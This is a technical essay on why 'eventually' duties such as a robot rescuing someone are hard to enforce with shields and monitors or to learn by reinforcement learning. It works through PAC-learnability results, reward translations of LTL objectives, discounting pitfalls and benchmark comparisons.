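The map has nine cells. At each step, the robot moves up, down, left or right to a neighbouring cell. Someone is in the water next to the middle cell of the bottom row, and the robot pulls them out when it reaches that cell. The numbers show how many moves the rescue takes from each cell.

| Depot: 3 | 2 | Customer: 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | Rescue: 0 | 1 |

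The winning region for the rescue starts as the rescue cell alone, and each round adds the cells from which the robot can reach the region in one move. After three rounds, the region covers the whole map, so a shield that keeps the robot inside it blocks nothing. The robot is always within three moves of the rescue cell, but it can drive back and forth between the depot and the customer forever and pass every check.

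A robot trained only to deliver parcels would do this. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each delivery. A round trip takes four moves, and with a discount factor of 0.99, endless deliveries starting from the depot are worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99⁴), or about 25.1. If the robot goes past the person first, it takes six moves to reach the customer instead of two, which delays every delivery by four moves and reduces the value to about 24.1. The same detour reduces the value by less if the robot makes it later, and not at all if the robot never makes it.

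The shield does help if the robot could make the rescue impossible. Suppose the right-hand cell of the middle row is a ditch that the robot can enter but not leave. The ditch is outside the winning region, so the shield blocks the three moves that lead into it. This is especially useful during training, when a robot tries moves more or less at random. But the robot can still deliver parcels forever and never perform the rescue.

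Staying in the winning region is enough to win a safety game, but it does not guarantee a rescue. Here the region consists of the cells from which some strategy leads to the rescue, and the robot must also get closer to the person. Each round trip leaves a rescue exactly as easy as before, so no move on such a trip justifies intervention by a shield. *Follow the STARs* (2025) likewise attributes the difficulty of enforcing liveness at run time partly to the fact that a shield has only a finite record to go on.

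### What monitors can enforce

The same problem came up earlier in computer security. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program and stop it if it is about to violate a policy. Many firewalls and access controls work like this. He identified three conditions that a policy must meet for such a monitor to enforce it:

- The policy judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
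- If a run is unacceptable so far, no continuation makes it acceptable. The monitor can't count on a good continuation, because the program might end first.
- If a run is unacceptable, this is already clear after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so these monitors can enforce only safety properties. Eventual rescue immediately fails the second condition. The duty is unfulfilled if the run ends while the person is still in the water, so a monitor that followed this logic would have to stop the robot before it moved.

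One of Schneider's examples is a seller who has been paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't guarantee the service, because the seller may do nothing. Another example is access to a shared resource. As with the rescue, a policy requiring access is a safety property only if it sets a maximum waiting time.

A monitor can't always enforce even a policy of this kind. If the maximum is in seconds, stopping the program doesn't help, because the clock keeps running. If it is in program steps, stopping the program technically prevents a violation, but the person stays in the river when the monitor switches the robot off. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor cannot prevent time from passing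 or a person from falling into the river.

Schneider also considered monitors that let the program try a different step instead of stopping it, and concluded that this option doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies. Monitors that can insert their own actions and hold back the program's actions are more powerful, and can enforce every safety property and some other properties. For instance, a monitor could hold back a payment until the seller provides the service and then let both go through together.

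This works for payments because they have no effect until the monitor releases them. A robot's movements can't be stored and released later in the same way. The monitor could insert the rescue itself, but it would then need a procedure for rescuing someone and a rule for when to step in. A rule to step in after k steps without a rescue would impose a deadline.

### Blocking moves can only enforce a deadline

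Unlike the monitors that Schneider studied, shields use a model of the environment to plan ahead, so they can enforce a deadline by making the robot set off in time. Suppose the robot in the nine-cell map starts at the depot and must reach the person within 10 moves. Each state of the game must now include the number of moves left as well as the robot's position, and a state is winning if the moves left are at least the distance to the person.

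The robot can make its first delivery after two moves and its second after six. Its seventh move may take it back to the middle of the top row, where it is two moves away from the person and has three left. Going on to the depot would put it three moves away with only two left, so the shield blocks that move. The shield then allows only the two moves down, and the robot rescues the person on its ninth move. Unlike in the endless example, each round trip uses up four of the remaining moves.

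Even a cleverer filter cannot force a rescue without setting a deadline if it only blocks moves. Suppose the moves the filter allows depend only on the history so far, and every infinite run it allows contains a rescue. Then, for some number k, every allowed run contains a rescue within k steps.

To see this, suppose there were no such k. Then the filter would allow rescue-free runs of every finite length. The robot has only finitely many possible first moves, so at least one of them must begin arbitrarily long rescue-free runs. Among the runs that begin with that move, arbitrarily long ones must share some second move, and so on. Together, these moves form an infinite run that the filter allows at every step and that never contains a rescue, which contradicts the assumption.

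The argument also holds when moves have uncertain outcomes, as long as each move has finitely many possible outcomes and the filter must ensure a rescue in every possible run. It doesn't hold if the rescue only has to happen with probability 1, because a filter that changes the probabilities of moves, instead of only blocking some of them, could ensure this without setting a deadline.

Any blocking filter that forces the rescue must therefore also interfere with some robots that would have made it anyway. With a deadline of 10 moves, the shield interferes with a robot that would have rescued the person on move 13. A longer deadline can allow that rescue but still interferes with later ones, and a filter that allows every finite delay also allows the robot to delay forever. Some newer shields handle liveness differently. For example, *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving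 Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep liveness goals achievable, while *Follow the STARs* aims to enforce them.

### Deadlines when outcomes are uncertain

Classical shields block every action that might lead to a bad state, however small the probability. If each move carries a one-in-a-million risk of a breakdown, no strategy is certain to meet a rescue deadline, so the winning region is empty. Probabilistic shields instead allow a violation with probability up to a chosen p.

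This raises a new difficulty, which Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove to be unavoidable for the kind of shield they define. Suppose that a robot is allowed to miss the deadline with probability at most one half. It starts on the north or south bank with equal probability, and on either bank it can go straight to the person or waste so much time that it is sure to be late. A robot that would waste time on only one bank is acceptable, but one that would do so on both is not. If a shield's only information is that the robot is on the north bank and about to waste time, it can't determine what the robot would have done on the south bank. It must therefore either interfere with some acceptable robots or let through some unacceptable ones.

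Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by having the agent divide up its risk in advance. The agent has a violation budget, which starts at p. With each move, it assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the expected value of these budgets must not exceed the current one. Suppose the budget is 0.1, and a shortcut has a 5% chance of leaving the robot certain to miss the deadline. That outcome needs a budget of 1, which uses up 0.05 of the total. The remaining 0.05 is spread over the other 95% of cases, so if the shortcut works, the robot may still take a risk of about 5.3% (0.05/0.95).

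Their shield also doesn't require the designer to know the probabilities. It estimates them from samples, puts a confidence interval around each, and uses the worst values in those intervals. They prove that, with high confidence, every policy the shield allows stays within the limit p, and that under certain conditions the best allowed policy earns nearly as much reward as the best safe one.

They tested this in three simulated environments, including a version of Pacman, with up to 20,000 samples for each state and action and a confidence level of 95%. Their shields met the required safety level throughout. Shields built by treating the estimated probabilities as exact often fell short of it when there were few samples. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the tests. Because their shields are cautious, the agents earned less reward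 when there were few samples, and sometimes there was too little data to build a shield at all.

A shield of this kind could enforce "rescue the person within 200 steps with probability at least 0.95", which is probably good enough for many real duties. But it couldn't enforce a rescue with no deadline, because its construction needs an automaton that recognises finite records after which a violation is certain, and no finite record rules out a later rescue. The shield would therefore calculate a risk of zero in every state and allow every policy, including one that makes deliveries forever.

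Samples alone are not enough, even for duties with a deadline. A move that never led into the ditch in 20,000 attempts might still do so once in a million. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows either which transitions are possible or a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition.

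## Two environments that no learner can reliably tell apart

A shield that estimates probabilities from samples needs some outside information about rare transitions. Yang and colleagues used pairs of very small environments to prove that any other method that has to learn an open-ended duty from experience needs it too.

In the simplest pair of environments for the river example, a robot on the bank must pull either a red lever or a blue lever at every step. A pull nearly always does nothing. In environment A, each pull of the red lever has a small probability p of lifting the person out, and each pull of the blue lever has the same probability p of permanently jamming the machinery, which makes a rescue impossible. In environment B, the levers' effects are swapped. The objective in both is F rescued.

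Each environment has a perfect policy, which is to always pull the lever that lifts. The robot then rescues the person almost surely, whereas always pulling the other lever almost surely jams the machinery. Both results hold however small p is, because the duty has no deadline.

Until a pull has an effect, the robot's experience is the same in both environments, so it can only guess which one it is in. The chance that at least one of N pulls has an effect is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 10⁻⁸ and a million pulls, this is about 1%, so about 99% of the time the robot learns nothing about which lever to choose. More pulls would help, but for any fixed number of pulls, a small enough p makes them almost useless.

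Pulling a mix of both levers doesn't help either. Some pull eventually has an effect, and whichever lever it is, it rescues the person in one environment and jams the machinery in the other. Any policy's success probabilities in A and B therefore add up to 1, so a policy that succeeds at least 90% of the time in A succeeds at most 10% of the time in B.

This gives a lower bound on the number of pulls. If the robot has seen no effect, it ends up with the same policies, with the same probabilities, in both environments. In at least one of them, its policy will then be bad at least half the time, so its overall chance of failing there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To bring this down to δ, it needs

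N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁸, that is about 160 million pulls. When p is small, halving it roughly doubles the number.

### Which objectives an agent can learn

The usual standard for learning from a finite number of samples is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the objective is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. The lever environments have three states and two actions whatever p is, but the number of pulls needed grows without limit as p shrinks, so F rescued is not PAC-learnable.

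Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed number H, the first H states of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it. "The person is out within 100 steps" is finitary. The standing duty to get people out within k steps of every fall, G(w → F≤k ¬w), is not finitary, even though every rescue has a deadline, because someone could fall in at any time. A designer who wants a PAC guarantee for it must also limit how long the duty lasts.

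The proof that no other formula is learnable uses a pair of environments like A and B for each one. Every non-finitary formula has a trace that repeats some loop forever, but after any number of rounds, a different continuation would have reversed the verdict. For instance, waiting forever violates F rescued, but a rescue after any number of waits satisfies it. Similarly, a river that stays empty forever satisfies G(w → F ¬w), but someone could fall in at any time and stay there, which would violate it. In the constructed environments, the agent repeats such a loop until a rare transition takes it to a region where the formula is true or to one where it is false. Which action leads to which region depends on the environment, so the bound for the levers carries over. The proof even covers learners that can try any action in any state without traveling there first.

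For the other direction, Yang and colleagues translate a finitary formula into an automaton that runs alongside the environment, and give a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts. The expected total reward over H steps is then the probability of satisfying the formula, and other researchers had already found PAC algorithms for tasks of fixed length. Apart from logarithmic factors, the one they use needs at most on the order of

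|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε

samples, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states (of environment and automaton combined) and actions. No transition probability appears in this expression.

The lever example shows why p doesn't matter when there is a deadline. If the robot has only 1,000 pulls and p is 10⁻⁸, even the lever that lifts succeeds only about once in 100,000 attempts. A robot that picks the lever that jams therefore has a chance of success within 0.00001 of the best policy's, which meets the PAC standard. A deadline makes the duty learnable partly because the robot no longer needs to find very slow routes to a rescue.

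Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, which combine five ways of turning LTL formulas into rewards with three standard learning methods. They ran these in one of the two small environments and on a grid with sticky cells and traps. In the small environment, they varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and estimated how often each algorithm came within 0.1 of the best policy. For each p, this frequency rose towards 1 with more samples, but smaller values of p required more samples to reach 0.9. They found the same pattern on the grid.

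They describe the growth as exponential, but their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p. They reduced p by a constant factor from one setting to the next, so growth like 1/p would look exponential across their settings. The experiments show that the algorithms people use depend on p, though experiments can't prove impossibility. Someone who didn't know p couldn't have said in advance how many samples would be enough.

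### "Never" is as hard to learn as "eventually"

Suppose the robot's only objective is never to jam the machinery. In environments A and B, almost every run ends in either a rescue or a jam, so every policy has the same chance of satisfying G ¬jammed as of satisfying F rescued. The robot therefore needs as many pulls to learn the safety property as to learn the liveness property.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved a similar result, starting from safety. Their example amounts to two parking places. The robot can stay where it is, or move to the other place and stay there. One place is perfectly safe, and the other carries a tiny chance of an accident at every step, so a robot that stays there forever almost surely has one. However many samples an algorithm is supposed to need, they can make the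 accident so rare that the algorithm would probably never see it. Since either place could be the dangerous one, the algorithm would have to recommend a different place in each case from the same observations.

The problem arises because a tiny change in a transition probability can reduce the chance of staying safe forever from 1 to 0. With discounted rewards, small errors in the probabilities cause only small errors in the value, because events in the distant future hardly count.

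Alur and colleagues note that their proof also works for "eventually" objectives with some changes. Their theorem is weaker than Yang and colleagues' in one respect, because it shows only that no single algorithm handles every safety objective, and one counterexample is enough to prove that. Yang and colleagues treat each formula separately and so find exactly which ones an algorithm can handle.

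Unbounded safety is therefore as hard to learn from samples as liveness, at least in the worst case. The two differ once the designer has a model, because a shield can then enforce safety by blocking moves, but blocking moves can't force an eventual rescue without a deadline.

### Knowing something about the environment in advance

These impossibility results concern learners that must cope with every possible environment. If a designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, then after 459 pulls that do nothing, the robot can conclude with 99% confidence that the lever has no effect. In 2014, Brázdil and colleagues published a PAC algorithm that relies on a known minimum probability, and Fu and Topcu published one for designers who know which transitions are possible. Ashok and colleagues' 2019 method, which also uses a minimum probability, stops when its time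 runs out and reports how far from optimal its policy might be, though this reported ε can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, assume instead that the designer knows how long the robot's long-run behaviour takes to show. A robot whose policy depends only on the current state eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The ε-recurrence time T is long enough that a robot following any such policy visits every state in such a group twice within T steps, with probability at least 1 − ε. For the levers with p = 10⁻⁸ and ε = 0.05, T is about 300 million steps.

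Their algorithm treats any action that it has tried too rarely as if it led to certain success. It computes the best policy under this optimistic model, follows it for T steps, updates the model and starts again. The optimism makes the robot explore, and the algorithm stops when its policy can reach only well-tested parts of the environment within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy is within 6ε of the best policy.

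In one test by Perez and colleagues, a robot on a small grid with a trap had to keep visiting two cells forever, which is a recurrence property like the duty to both Anna and Ben. With T = 19 and ε = 0.05, the formula in their theorem requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they saw it return was optimal, although the guarantee allowed a shortfall of 0.3. They suspect that far fewer tries would be enough.

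If the designer knows only the smallest probability p of any possible transition, they offer the bound

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p^|S|).

With 10 states, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 740 billion steps. The minimum probability also has to cover every possible transition, and a manufacturer may have good data on how often a winch jams but not on failures that nobody has thought of.

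### Getting it right in the limit

Alur and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could at least converge in the limit for all LTL objectives. Such an algorithm keeps sampling and revising its policy forever, and almost surely the success probability of its current policy approaches the best possible, though this may take arbitrarily long. The levers don't prevent this, because a robot that keeps pulling them will almost surely see an effect eventually and can choose correctly from then on. This assumes that the robot can return to the start after a jam, which is possible in a simulator but might not be at a real river.

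Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, showed that a learner can reach optimal policies in the limit. They translate the objective into an average reward per step and solve a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the tolerance is 1/k and the failure probability is at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so almost surely only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy learned is exactly optimal.

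Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, treat "eventually" objectives directly, without translating them into rewards. Their algorithm guesses the minimum transition probability and keeps lowering the guess. In stage k, it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ. It aims for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. Each stage has four steps:

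1. The algorithm simulates many runs, mostly using the actions that looked best in the previous stage but sometimes choosing at random, and counts how often each action led to each state.
2. It looks for groups of states in which the robot can stay forever. Before accepting a group, it checks that it has tried the relevant actions often enough to have noticed any way out with a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ.
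3. It merges each group into a single state and calculates lower and upper bounds on the chance of reaching the goal.
4. It derives a policy from the actions with the highest upper bounds.

The merging prevents a circular calculation. Without it, if the robot can drive back and forth between two cells, each cell's upper bound can stay at 1 merely because the other's is 1, even if neither cell leads to the goal.

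The proof starts from the stage where 1/2ᵏ falls below the true minimum probability, which is stage 27 for the levers with p = 10⁻⁸. From then on the assumption is correct, and with enough simulations every stage meets its targets. Only finitely many policies always take the same action in the same state, so there is a gap between their best success probability and the next best. Once 1/2ᵏ is smaller than this gap, any such policy within the tolerance must be exactly optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so almost surely only finitely many stages fail.

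The algorithm therefore produces only optimal policies from some stage on, but it can't detect when it has reached that stage. In temporal logic, the guarantee has the form FG optimal, which no finite record of training can confirm.

Palasamudram and colleagues also give a lower bound on the gap in terms of the environment. For nine states, four actions and transition probabilities of 0, ½ or 1, the bound is 2⁻¹⁶², so the tolerance is certain to be small enough by stage 162.

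This answers Alur and colleagues' question for "eventually" objectives, but Le and colleagues had already answered it for all of LTL. Palasamudram and colleagues credit them with the first such result but say it shows only that the values converge. They present as an advance their own result that the learner eventually produces only optimal policies, though Le and colleagues' theorem appears to give this too. The newer paper's clearer contributions are relating the decisive stage to properties of the environment and including an implementation.

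They tested the implementation on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each. In the median benchmark, the policies' success probability settled at stage 2, far earlier than the worst-case bounds suggest. This is encouraging, but in at least one benchmark the goal is unreachable, so every policy is optimal there. The program also includes practical adjustments, and the algorithm in the proof could be too slow to use. With 10 states, four actions and one random choice in ten, the proof's worst-case estimate for stage 2 is already more than 10²² simulations.

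On a benchmark called Dining Philosophers, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the algorithm's bounds on its success probability only began to converge around stage 16. In between, the robot would already have been following the best policy, but its designer could not yet have known this from the bounds.

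## Turning "eventually" into a reward

Most reinforcement learning software maximises a discounted sum of rewards, so an engineer using it for an eventual duty first has to turn the duty into a reward. The obvious way is to reward the robot for the rescue.

### Rescue first or never

Suppose that each delivery earns 1 and takes 10 steps, the rescue earns R and also takes 10 steps, and there are always more parcels. The person can't drown, so waiting changes nothing for them. Write d for γ¹⁰, the discount over one task. A robot that only makes deliveries collects d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d). If it makes n deliveries, then the rescue, and then carries on delivering, one of these rewards is R instead of 1, and the total is

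d/(1 − d) + (R − 1)dⁿ⁺¹.

If R is above 1, this total is highest for n = 0, so the robot rescues the person first. If R is below 1, the second term is a loss, which shrinks as n grows and disappears only if the robot never makes the rescue. With R = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the loss is about 0.09 if the robot rescues the person immediately, 0.033 if it does so after 10 deliveries, and 0.000004 after 100. The best plan from the start is therefore never to make the rescue, and because the robot faces the same choice after each delivery, it keeps to that plan.

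The threshold is exactly 1 only because the two tasks take equally long. If the rescue takes 40 steps, R has to be about 4.7 when γ is 0.99, or about 4 when γ is very close to 1, to make up for the delay to all later deliveries. The designer therefore has to know how much delivery work a rescue displaces. Penalizing the robot by c for every step that the person spends in the water requires the same calculation, because a rescue then avoids a total discounted penalty of c/(1 − γ), or 100c if γ is 0.99.

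A designer could play safe and set R to 1,000, but this turns the duty to rescue the person eventually into a duty to rescue them first. In this set-up, no value of R makes the robot finish a few deliveries and then go. (At exactly R = 1 it might, but only because all schedules tie, including the one without a rescue.)

### A likely rescue now or a certain one later

As the example of the shortcut and the bridge showed, discounting can also mislead a robot whose only task is to rescue the person. Whether it does depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose one plan is a gamble that rescues the person at the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes a rescue impossible, while another plan is certain to rescue the person after 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and the certain rescue is worth 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818, so the robot gambles. With γ = 0.999, the gamble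 is worth 0.899 and the certain rescue is worth 0.980, so the robot chooses the certain rescue.

Raising the discount factor solves the problem here, but how far to raise it depends on the environment. In this example the two options tie at γ ≈ 0.9945. If the certain rescue took 200 steps, γ would have to be above 0.9994, and if it took 2,000, above 0.9999. For any given finite environment, there is a discount factor that is high enough, but a designer who doesn't know the environment can't tell what it is.

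Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward captures "eventually" for all transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the robot's whole history. Adapted roughly to the river example, their proof starts with a robot that can use either a grab, which rescues the person immediately or makes rescue impossible, or a winch, which may or may not lift the person at each step.

1. Suppose the grab always works and the winch never does. A correct reward must then value the grab more highly, by some margin.
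2. Because of discounting, everything that happens after some step t is worth less than half of that margin.
3. Now suppose instead that the winch works with a tiny probability at each step, and that the grab very occasionally fails. The winch now rescues the person almost surely, so it is the right choice.
4. In nearly all runs with the winch, however, nothing happens during the first t steps, and whatever happens later counts for too little to close the gap. The robot still uses the grab.

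For example, with a reward of 1 for the rescue and γ = 0.99, a grab that works 99% of the time is worth about 0.98, and a winch that works once in 10,000 steps is worth about 0.01.

### Rewarding an automaton

The standing duty GF ¬w, "infinitely often the water is empty", also needs a reward that keeps coming, since people can fall in again. The usual method gets one from the formula in four steps:

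1. A program translates the formula into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite machine that reads the trace step by step and accepts it if the machine passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Two states are enough for GF ¬w. The machine goes to "dry", which is accepting, whenever w is false, and to "wet" whenever w is true.
2. The program combines the automaton with the MDP. Each state of this product consists of a state of the environment and a state of the automaton, and every move of the robot updates both. The automaton can simply run alongside the simulator, so nobody has to know the transition probabilities.
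3. The robot receives a reward whenever the automaton is in an accepting state.
4. A standard learning algorithm maximises the discounted reward, with a discount factor close to 1.

For GF ¬w, the automaton adds no information beyond the current state. For the duty to both Anna and Ben, GF ¬a ∧ GF ¬b, it is more useful because it can track which of them must be out next. It passes through an accepting state each time both have had a turn out, so the robot earns rewards even if they are never out together.

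The simplest version of step 3 gives the same reward at every visit to an accepting state, which can produce the wrong policy for every discount factor. Suppose the robot can go on rescuing people forever, which leaves the water empty at one step in ten. It could instead try to put up a net, which works with probability 0.9, and then nobody ever falls in again. Otherwise, the attempt wrecks the robot while someone is in the water. The net earns about 0.9/(1 − γ) and the endless rescues about 0.1/(1 − γ), so the robot tries the net however close γ is to 1. Many people might prefer the net too, but the formula requires only that the water be empty infinitely often, which is certain with endless rescues and has a probability of 0.9 with the net.

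Sadigh and colleagues proposed an early translation from LTL to discounted rewards in 2014. Alur and colleagues describe two later schemes that avoid counting how often the robot reaches an accepting state.

Hahn and colleagues (2019) made each visit to an accepting state end the run in success with a small probability 1 − λ, and had the robot maximise its chance of success. Infinitely many visits almost surely lead to success, however rare they are, so endless rescues now score 1 and the net scores 0.9. But a robot that makes only finitely many visits may also succeed. Suppose each rescue clears the water of people for one step and has a one-in-a-thousand risk of wrecking the robot. The robot will then almost surely break down and leave someone in the water for ever, which violates its duty. It still scores about 0.91 with λ = 0.99, which is more than the net, but about 0.09 with λ = 0.9999.

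Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) used two discount factors. In accepting states, the robot receives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and the future is discounted by γ₁. In all other states, it receives no reward and the future is discounted by γ₂, which is closer to 1. The total can't exceed 1, and long gaps between accepting states reduce it only slightly if γ₂ is high enough. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.9999, endless rescues score about 0.92 and the net scores about 0.90, which is the right order. With γ₂ = 0.999, endless rescues score only 0.53.

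Both schemes provably work if their parameters are close enough to 1. How close depends on the transition probabilities, as Alur and colleagues note, so in practice people pick a large default value and hope it is enough. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) raises the same objection, that nobody can certify a fixed choice in advance. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes the rewards depend on a counter, but its theorem likewise establishes only that a suitable reward bound and discount factor exist. The paper also leaves open whether any such guarantee is possible for continuous states and actions, which most real robots have.

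Choosing an extremely high discount factor as a precaution makes learning slow. Even if the transition probabilities are known, the standard calculation is guaranteed only to reduce its error to γ times its previous value each round. Reducing the error tenfold can therefore take about 230 rounds with γ = 0.99 and about 23,000 with γ = 0.9999.

### Rewards that need no threshold

Le and colleagues' translation into average rewards has no parameter that depends on the transition probabilities. It uses a reward machine, an automaton that gives out rewards, to record every kind of transition the robot has made so far. Once these transitions include a way to keep returning to an accepting state forever, the machine fixes one action for each state involved. The robot then earns a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it sticks to these actions.

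With this reward, rescuing people endlessly earns an average of 1, because the robot is rewarded both while driving to the next person and when no one is in the water. The net still averages 0.9. Any policy's average reward is at most its probability of fulfilling the duty, and the two are equal for the best policies. A policy whose average reward is within ε of the best therefore also has a probability of fulfilling the duty within ε of the best.

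Le and colleagues prove that a reward for single transitions can't always replace a reward machine with memory, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit has no effect on the long-run average, so this car gets the same average reward as one that never goes. The machine can be very large, because the number of possible sets of transitions grows exponentially with the number of transitions. But if the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine can be as small as the automaton for the formula.

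### Learning the chance of a rescue directly

Another way to avoid the threshold is to learn the probability of reaching a goal without discounting. This works for more than single rescues because, as Palasamudram and colleagues explain, any LTL duty leads to an "eventually" problem in the product of environment and automaton. From some states in the product, the robot can fulfil the duty almost surely, and the best policy maximises the chance of reaching one of them. Identifying these states requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are.

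Chang and Bansal adapted Q-learning to this problem. Their algorithm keeps a table with one number for each state and action, which estimates the chance of reaching the goal if the robot takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The value is fixed at 1 for the goal and 0 for dead ends. After each move, the algorithm shifts the number for that move towards the highest number in the new state. Ordinary Q-learning would first multiply that highest number by γ. Without γ, the certain rescue after 20 steps is correctly valued at 1 and the gamble at 0.9.

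Chang and Bansal prove that the table converges to the true probabilities and that the policy derived from it is optimal from some point on. Ordinary Q-learning converges because γ shrinks errors. Their proof instead uses the expected time until the run ends. If that time is at most T from every state, each round multiplies a suitably weighted error by at most 1 − 1/T. The designer doesn't have to know T, but T must be finite, so the robot must be unable to put off the end of the run forever.

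This condition excludes the case of the stranded person. On the nine-cell map from the discussion of shields, a rescue stays possible however long the robot delivers parcels, so the true probability for every move is 1. These probabilities give the robot no reason to head for the person, and if it breaks ties badly, it never gets there.

The standard remedy is to merge the states among which the robot could stay forever, as Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm does. On the nine-cell map, this turns the eight cells other than the rescue cell into one state, and the only remaining actions are the three moves into the rescue cell. But Chang and Bansal's algorithm doesn't identify which states to merge. Chang and Bansal merged them before training on the three benchmarks that needed it, and they call handling the general case the most pressing next step.

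The results on nine standard benchmarks look very strong. The better of Chang and Bansal's two versions stores a whole run, then updates the table backwards from the last move. Within the 36-hour limit, it estimated the best success probability to within 0.01 on every benchmark, whereas Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm did so on two. On the six benchmarks where the best policy is certain to succeed, the reported sample counts range from 5 to 215.

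Those six are easy for this algorithm, though. The first update of each entry copies the value of the next state, so one successful run writes a 1 all the way back to the start, and 1 is the correct value. On a seventh benchmark the best probability is about 0.00002, so the initial guess of 0 is already close enough. The other two, with best probabilities of 0.551 and 0.5, are more informative, and they took about 10,000 and 10 million samples respectively. The comparison also covers estimates rather than policies, and Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm tends to find the best policy long before its estimates are accurate.

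### Learning in a single lifetime

The automaton schemes usually assume that training consists of episodes, after each of which the simulator puts the robot back at the start. A robot that learns on the job has no such reset. In 2022, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a translation for this situation. They later extended it, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, report. (Omega-regular properties are those that Büchi automata can recognise, a slightly larger class than LTL.)

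The method applies to absolute liveness properties. A property is of this kind if at least one trace satisfies it and adding any finite prefix to a satisfying trace gives another satisfying trace. In LTL, this means that φ is satisfiable and equivalent to Fφ. This is stricter than ordinary liveness, but F rescued and GF ¬w both qualify. "The bridge is clear at the first step, or the person eventually comes out" is a liveness property but not an absolute one. If the bridge is clear at first and the person never comes out, the trace satisfies the property, but adding an earlier step in which the bridge is blocked and the person doesn't come out makes it fail. Long-run averages suit absolute liveness because they don't depend on any finite beginning either.

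The translation gives the robot a reward of 1 each time the automaton makes an accepting transition. It also adds an action that resets the automaton to its starting state while the robot stays where it is. This action carries a penalty. Some automata need the reset because they require a guess. For example, if the duty is to park for good on one bank or the other, the robot must at some point guess which bank it will be. If it guesses the north bank and then settles on the south bank, it never earns another reward unless it resets the automaton and guesses again.

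The penalty c must be severe enough that no policy gains more reward by resetting forever. How severe depends on how rarely such a policy can reset, which depends on the environment. The theorem therefore guarantees success only "for a suitable value of c", so this method also has an unknown threshold. The standing duty GF ¬w has no such threshold, because its two-state automaton never needs a reset.

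The more restrictive assumption is that the environment is communicating, meaning the robot can reach any state from any other. This rules out ditches, drowning and machinery that jams for good. In such an environment, the best probability of fulfilling an absolute liveness property is either 0 or 1. The dilemma about the net can't arise, because a wrecked robot could always recover. Counting visits to accepting states is then harmless, since a policy with the highest average keeps visiting them.

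This assumption rules out the original example of the stranded person. If they never fall in again after the rescue, no policy leads back to the states in which they are in the water, so the environment isn't communicating. The 2025 paper also allows states that every policy eventually leaves for good, but the states before the rescue don't qualify, because the robot could stay in them forever. The guarantee does cover the standing duty in a place where people can fall in repeatedly.

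Kazemi et al. compared their method with those of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. in ten simulated environments. They first trained each method without resets in each environment, using 200 random combinations of settings for 10 million steps each. In every environment, at least some settings led their method to a policy that succeeds with probability 1. In many environments, the older methods found no such policy with any of the 200 combinations.

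They then allowed the older methods to reset the environment and tuned all three by hand. The table shows how many seconds training took in half of the environments, averaged over five runs.

| Environment | States, including the automaton | Average reward, no resets | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
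| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

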